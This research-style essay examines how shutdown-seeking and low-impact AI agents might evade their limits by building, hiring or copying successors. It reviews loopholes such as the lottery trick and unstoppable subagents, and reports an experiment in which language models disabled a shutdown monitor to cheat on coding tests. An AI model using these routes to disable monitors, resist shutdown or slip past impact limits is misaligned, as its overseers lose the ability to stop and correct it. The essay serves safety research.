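It also matters how long the agent wants to stay off. If it wants to shut down only temporarily, Goldstein and Robinson expect it might set up defenses against people who could permanently disable it while it was off, especially if it also had another goal such as making paperclips. They think an agent that wanted to be off permanently would have less reason to do this. But it would have a reason to stop anyone from restarting it. Tyler imagines a machine that destroys itself with a nuclear bomb to make sure it stays off. Arbital describes a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe so that nobody can ever switch the AI back on.

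These cases come from a preference about the future. A rule about the present would avoid them by requiring the agent to take no further action once the target is met. That rule forbids building a guardian, even one that would save the agent from many actions later. A rule to minimize the total number of actions would not rule out guardians. An agent that expected a thousand more orders might use 20 actions to build a machine that stopped people from giving them.

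But a preference for inaction covers only the agent's own actions, so by itself it is another measure that ignores successors. If it applied before the target was met, the agent would choose plan C, flip the switch and wait. As a partial remedy, Tyler suggests putting the machine into a quiescent state before switching it off. In that state, its utility depends on not doing anything that used to earn it utility. He hopes this would also motivate the machine to call off its subcontractors and minions, but that would work only if the machine counted their actions as its own.

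Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about successors. They argue that a shutdown-seeking AI that wanted help making paperclips would face the same risks as human designers, and so would probably build helpers that also sought shutdown. This assumes that the AI cares how its helpers turn out. If the AI will be permanently off by then, it needs them to finish the paperclips and not switch it back on, but a maximizer could do both.

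A preference for inaction therefore works better as an addition to an impact measure than as a replacement for one. Suppose an agent must first meet its target, then keep its expected impact within the tolerance of 5, and then take as few actions as possible. The impact measure compares the outcome of the whole plan with a world in which the agent never acted. Plans B and C exceed the tolerance. The plan with the machine that holds the world still is within it but takes more actions than plan A, so the agent makes its paperclips and stops. This rule is an illustration, not a published design. It would still favor a helper over plan A whenever the helper saved actions and its predicted impact was 5 or less. If the agent underestimated what the helper would become, it could choose a maximizer by mistake.

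## Can an agent's successors be constrained directly?

A rule that constrains successors directly might stop an agent from starting a maximizer by mistake, without relying on the agent's forecasts. The simplest rule would forbid the agent from building any successors.

### What would the rule forbid?

A working ban on successors would repair many safety designs at once, as Armstrong explains in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). An agent limited to a certain number of computer cycles can use some of them to build a successor with no such limit. An agent in a sealed box can stay inside while it arranges for an unboxed copy of itself. Many other safety restrictions can be evaded in the same way.

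But the ban needs a definition of "successor", and Armstrong thinks a good one is almost impossible to find. He asks whether a corporation is a successor, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or a person the agent has won over. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. If the definition is too narrow, an agent with a reason to build a successor will build one that falls just outside it. If the definition is broad enough to include thermostats, the ban rules out many harmless plans.

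His best attempt defined a successor as an intelligence that plans and reacts to events. If a meteor were heading for Earth, a powerful successor would deflect it, so one could test for successors by checking whether large natural events would still have their usual effects. But the agent could program its successor not to react in whatever way the test measured. The test could even give the opposite of the right answer, for example if an alien on the meteor planned to take over the solar system unless it found a successor on Earth.

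Some successors don't need to react to anything. A robot that only goes straight makes no choices, like the rolling boulder in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, so a definition of successors that covers only things that make choices would let the agent use such a robot.

A later definition has a similar gap. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behavior if their actions had different effects. The post *Discovering Agents* applies this definition to a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave the same way, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, a trained AI system with frozen parameters is generally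 not an agent, but its training process is. This may be the right answer for analyzing causal models, which is the definition's purpose. But a ban on successors that used this definition would let an agent switch on a finished maximizer.

In 2016, Armstrong considered measuring how much information a machine processes. In one example, an agent wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. Someone will announce the right door while the agent is asleep, but the agent can leave a robot to act for it. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that understands the announcement always succeeds. The success rate therefore indicates how much information the robot uses.

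Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to locate the guard first, and an unarmed one has to negotiate. The robot with the bomb processes the least information, so a ban based on this measure would restrict it least. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

### No successors, or no influential ones?

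Because successors are hard to define, Armstrong suggests limiting their influence instead. Most low-impact methods let an agent build successors and leave them running, but are meant to stop them from having much effect. He considers this an improvement, though he would rather not have successors around if the definition of influence had loopholes. The method he found most promising requires that nobody can later detect that the agent existed, which a surviving successor would violate by being evidence of the agent.

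*Detecting agents and subagents*, also by Armstrong, proposes a way to find influential successors without defining them. Suppose a resource-gathering agent sees a snapshot of the world but can pass only a little of that information to a copy of itself. It would probably mention any superintelligent rival first. Armstrong identifies a powerful agent as whatever in the snapshot is most valuable to know about, or to change. If that value suddenly shifts from one place to another, the agent at the first place may have built a successor.

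The method can also distinguish a successor that the first agent controls from one that it doesn't. If the first agent is in control, changing that agent's goal would still make a large difference. This is useful because the loophole in AUP depends on a successor that the agent can't freely redirect.

An agent could try to hide by basing its behavior on a scrambled summary of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, so that every atom seemed important. Armstrong replies that one could check whether the atoms would still matter if the agent were absent. A commenter observed that his definition describes powerful things rather than agents, which matters little if the aim is to prevent dangerous maximizers. But to follow a rule based on importance, an agent would have to predict, before switching a machine on, how important it would become. The rule would therefore depend on the agent's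 forecasts, as an outcome-based impact measure does.

### Helpers as part of the agent

Tyler would have the agent treat the minions it builds as part of its own body, so that switching itself off includes switching them off. It should also keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop work, but not switch them off. He combines this with the quiescent state before shutdown. Designers would also have to specify in detail what being off means, and stop the machine regularly to inspect it. Tyler expects people to be reluctant to stop it because it will be so useful while it is running.

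If it worked, this change would fix several of the penalties that an agent can avoid by delegating. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent would incur the same penalty for sending a robot close to the red button as for walking there itself. A preference for inaction would also apply to the robot's actions, so an agent could no longer appear idle while a maximizer did its work.

The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the agent. Tyler cites the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that an organism's phenotype extends beyond its body, but this gives no clear boundary. If only minions count toward an agent's impact, Tyler's distinction between minions and subcontractors also gives the agent a reason to prefer subcontractors. The agent could hire an existing maximizer for plan C and tell it to stop when the paperclips were finished, as Tyler requires, but the maximizer could ignore the instruction.

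### A successor that another agent can veto

In 2015 Armstrong also proposed a way to produce a safe successor from the conflicting goals of two maximizers. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ some other goal. The first maximizer aims for high $u$ and low $v$, but doesn't yet know what either goal is, only that it is easy to get close to the maximum of $u$. It can only design a successor, which will learn what $u$ is when it starts work. A second maximizer, which aims for high $v$ and cares slightly about $u$, can veto the design.

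The first maximizer won't propose a successor that would raise $v$ a lot, and the second will veto one that would lower it a lot. Since $v$ could be almost anything, the successor has to do its task while leaving nearly every other goal about as achievable as before. Armstrong wanted such a successor to be a poor ally and a weak enemy to maximizers. It should not build a maximizer for some particular goal, because that would change how well that goal was satisfied.

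A commenter found a way around this with a lottery. Suppose the world currently satisfies some goal $v$ to a degree of 0.6, on a scale where a $v$-maximizer would bring it to 1 and a $v$-minimizer to 0. If the successor hands the world to the maximizer with probability 0.6 and to the minimizer otherwise, the expected value is still

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6.$$

The commenter proposed adjusting such odds for almost every goal at once, then picking one goal at random and letting its maximizer take over. Neither of Armstrong's maximizers would object, because the expected values would barely change. But some maximizer would certainly take over, and its goal would probably be unlike human values. The climate agent that randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect has the same weakness.

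The commenter also worried that the list of possible goals might not mention anything like minds, so a successor could lobotomize everyone without affecting any goal on the list. Armstrong answered that this would remove human opposition and so make almost any $v$ easier to maximize, and that the two maximizers would notice this. His answer is reasonable for a successor that simply disables people, but the lottery can be set up to cancel out such changes.

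### Helpers with an off switch

A more modest requirement is that people can stop whatever the agent builds. One condition in the 2015 paper that introduced the term "corrigible" is that a corrigible agent should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. An agent that accepts changes to its own goal may not care whether its successors obey them. Armstrong notes that such an agent has no present desire for helpers that would obey the goal it might have later.

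*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this choice. The agent runs a car factory and can make ten cars per step. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterward. An electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car in a step to lobby them to press it earlier or later. The simulated agent predicts everything perfectly, and without any correction it lobbies people to press the button later.

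Holtman removes this motive by correcting the reward. When people press the button, the agent receives the value it could have expected under the old goal, minus the value it can expect under the new one. It then gains nothing by hastening or delaying the press. However, until they press it, the agent mostly plans as if they never will.

The agent can also build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. There are two versions of the subagent that cost the same, one that stops when the main agent sends a signal and one that never stops.

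| Design | Which subagent does it build? | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | the stoppable one | yes |
| Full correction | either one | no |
| Full correction and a safeguard for the new goal | the stoppable one | no |
| 90% of the correction | the stoppable one | a little |

The uncorrected agent wants an off switch because it expects the button press and would otherwise lose reward for ten unwanted petrol cars per step. The full correction removes this reason, so the agent is indifferent to having a switch. The safeguard imposes a penalty of 10,000 at any step where an agent with the new goal could expect a total reward below 5. After the button press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 per step and the main line could earn only 10 from electric cars, so building an unstoppable line would trigger the penalty. Applying only 90% of the correction also works, because the agent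 still cares slightly about what happens after the press, but this brings back some of the lobbying.

The agent with only the full correction is in much the same position as a satisfied agent. Its goal ranks two plans equally, even though one of them leaves something running that nobody can stop. A secondary preference for low impact could break the tie, but AUP might favor the plan that leaves the unstoppable system running, because it penalizes increases in the agent's measured ability, and a helper that the agent can redirect increases that ability.

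The safeguard covers only what the new goal measures. Holtman's example is a subagent that makes petrol engines but not whole cars. The reward counts only finished cars, so none of the agents in the table has a reason to make this subagent stoppable. A penalty for every unstoppable subagent would fix this in principle, but designers would have to define "subagent" and "stopped". They would also have to handle cases such as a hobby club that the agent subsidizes and whose members build engines for fun. The agent would probably stop the subsidy after the button press, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent its members from starting another with their own money.

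Holtman mostly relies on a motive he expects capable agents to have anyway. In an unpredictable world, an agent doesn't know exactly what it will need later, so helpers it can stop and redirect are more useful. This motive is weak for a satisfied agent, which may not expect to need anything later. Holtman also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than components without them, which could influence a satisfied agent's choice if it broke ties by cost.

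### Successors that inherit the agent's goals

In Nayebi's model, every successor must have the same five ranked goals as its parent, not just an off switch. Deference to humans ranks first and a bounded task reward ranks last. He proves that an agent that plans perfectly and has learned its goals exactly will never act without approval, lie or take a step that incurs an impact penalty. If its planning or learned goals are slightly wrong, the probability of any such failure stays below a bound that grows with the errors.

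The proof covers the agent's own behavior at each step. Nayebi makes successors safe by defining the spawn action so that every new process inherits the five goals. Each successor then satisfies the same conditions as its parent, and so does anything it spawns. The proof contains no argument that the agent would choose safe successors over unsafe ones.

Without inheritance, the impact term may not deter an agent from building a maximizer. If the maximizer will do nothing for the first few steps, the penalty for building it could be zero. Damage the maximizer does later can add to the penalty, but this deters the agent only if the agent cares enough about those later steps.

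In the range where the proof works, the agent hardly does. The proof requires the safety margin for each goal to exceed a bound on all later rewards, which is possible only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is small. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 or lower, but this overlooks the fact that the weights on the three higher-ranked goals also add to later rewards. With those included, the conditions require

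$$1 > \frac{9\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/10. At that level, the agent gives an effect three steps away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards to cover more patient agents, but doesn't work out this case.

Deference gives some protection even if the agent's successors don't inherit it. The agent asks for approval before it acts, so a person could refuse to let it build a maximizer. But that person would have to understand the request, and Nayebi points out that a truthful message can still leave out crucial information.

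Inheritance also applies only to the official spawn action, and the model allows other actions, such as writing. An agent could write the code for a maximizer and leave it for someone else to run, and the definition of spawning would not give that program the five goals. Nayebi would hard-wire the goals in practice, but he acknowledges that attackers could overwrite them. He therefore asks whether anyone could test whether an altered agent was still safe.

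### Why no general test can certify a successor

Nayebi proves that no test can do this for every possible agent. He uses the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will stop or run forever. No program can answer this question correctly for all programs.

No test can correctly sort all agents into safe and unsafe, because such a test would also solve the halting problem. For any program $P$, we can build an agent that runs $P$, does something catastrophic if $P$ stops, and otherwise does nothing else. This agent is unsafe exactly when $P$ stops, so a test that classified it correctly would also determine whether $P$ stops.

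Some successors can still be verified. A program that prints "nine" and exits, for example, is easy to check. The proof rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every agent, in every environment, with no time limit. Nayebi mentions restricting agents to a class that a test can handle, but he thinks people are unlikely to accept this. He prefers to check behavior over a limited number of steps.

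He argues that this check is efficient, because the tester can simulate the agent many times and count the failures. His definition of safety requires a failure rate of zero, but the procedure in his proof declares an agent safe if its estimated rate is below 1/4. An agent that caused a catastrophe in 10% of runs would usually pass. A stricter cut-off would help with that, but a successor set to start work later would still pass any test that ended before then.

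*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds similar limits for agents that modify themselves. It examines tests that compare an agent with a proposed modification of it. It also discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Under this rule, an agent whose capped goal was already certain to be met would never turn itself into a maximizer, because no rewrite could raise its expected utility. But the rule covers only rewrites, so the agent could still build a maximizer as a separate machine.

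*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes ways around these limits and their drawbacks. Designers can allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which reduces the agent's capacity to improve. They can require a proof of safety before every action, which also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Or they can have the agent halt after each change until it passes a new test, which makes it slow and less available, and the test might be wrong.

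An agent with a capped goal could tolerate these drawbacks more easily than a maximizer. If it needs help making nine paperclips, it doesn't need the most capable helper, so it loses little by choosing from a short list of simple machines that people have already checked. A maximizer would gain from every improvement the list excluded. However, the list restrains the agent only if it can't create a successor any other way, and ensuring that again requires a definition of a successor.

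### Penalizing successors that resist correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with a method for making the agent itself accept correction. The agent can refuse any change to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent changes in other ways, such as by taking a detour to disable an off switch. The method then gives each action the reward it would have received if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. The agent's best choice is to do what it would have done anyway and accept the change.

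To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that is not recursively corrigible. A recursively corrigible agent accepts correction and has no incentive to create agents that are not recursively corrigible themselves. With $Q_G(s,a)$ as the total reward that the original goal $G$ would lead the agent to expect after action $a$, the modified reward is

$$R_P(s,a) = Q_G(s,a) - \delta_P\,\mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{NRC}}].$$

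Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{NRC}}$ is the set of actions that create successors of the forbidden type, and the last factor is 1 if $a$ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\delta_P$ is larger than the difference between the best and worst possible values of $Q_G$, so no gain in $Q_G$ could offset it. If plans were worth between 0 and 1, for example, $\delta_P$ could be 1.1. Building an uncorrectable maximizer that made success 99.9% certain would then score 0.999 − 1.1 = −0.101, which is worse than doing nothing.

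The agent can also refuse changes to its successors without penalty. Otherwise, it might avoid building correctable helpers because people could later change what those helpers do. The first method then turns the penalized goal into one that accepts correction.

The method gives the agent a strong reason to obey a ban on creating certain successors. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, but the proof assumes that the set of forbidden actions is known. A full definition of actions that create agents is outside the paper's scope. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests forbidding actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. That ban would not stop an agent from switching on a maximizer someone else had trained, or from persuading a person to train one.

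Hudson also states that the method doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests a change. But the theorem measures performance by the penalized goal, so it doesn't count what the agent loses by giving up useful helpers that can't be corrected. As with the list of approved machines, this loss should be small for an agent that needs only nine paperclips.

A successor can also accept correction and still be a maximizer. If the agent made its nine paperclips and then switched on a correctable paperclip maximizer, this rule would not penalize it. People could stop the maximizer if they noticed it in time, but Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop. The agent would still have to use the low-impact tie-break to choose between this plan and simply making the paperclips, so its impact measure would need to count what the successor did.

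Hudson's experiments tested whether agents accept correction themselves. In one gridworld, a tile on the way to the goal sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents trained with the new method accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, while those trained in other ways did so in less than 10%. None of the experiments let an agent create another agent.

### Are exact copies safer?

Discussion of POST-Agency, another approach to shutdown, produced a more optimistic argument about successors. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such an agent may prefer one future to another only if both last equally long, so it does not prefer later shutdown to earlier shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments in which such agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing almost at random between shorter and longer runs.

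The proposal's defender concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create successors that people can shut down. But an AI system can copy itself exactly by copying a long list of parameters, and an exact copy would be just as willing to shut down. To make a copy that resisted shutdown but kept its capabilities, the agent would have to find the right parameters to change. It would probably need to train the new agent, and would then have its own problem of getting that agent to do what it wanted. People could also watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

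The defender adds that a POST agent won't give up anything it values to make an early shutdown less likely. It would therefore not use extra resources to build a successor secretly, so people would probably notice the attempt. This depends on secrecy taking extra resources, which it wouldn't if nobody was watching.

The copying argument is strongest for an agent that needs help doing more of the same work. If a satisfied agent copied itself exactly, the copy would have the same capped goal and the same preference for low impact. Copying might also be the easiest way to get help, which would matter to an agent that used as few actions as possible. But an agent that treats all adequate plans as equal has no reason to prefer the easiest.

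The argument covers only successors that are modified copies of the agent. The agent could also switch on an existing maximizer, hire one, or build a simple machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, all without retraining its own parameters.

AI systems with identical parameters can also behave differently. *EffGen* (2026) describes software in which a language-model agent creates subagents to handle parts of a task. Each subagent uses the same model as its parent but gets new instructions, half as many steps and, depending on the settings, different tools and a fresh memory. If the original agent's cap was in its instructions rather than its parameters, the subagent might not inherit it.

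Hudson's experiment with language models suggests that instructions can greatly affect whether a model resists shutdown. Three models worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the instructions gave them the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the instructions described the corrigible version of the goal, the same models disabled it 1.0% of the time. This change required no new training, though training might make willingness to shut down more robust than instructions alone do.

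Even copies that behave identically can do more together than their designers would allow one agent to do. Suppose an agent accepts any impact up to 5, and its impact measure ignores successors. It could make a hundred copies that each stay within the limit but together have an impact of up to 500.
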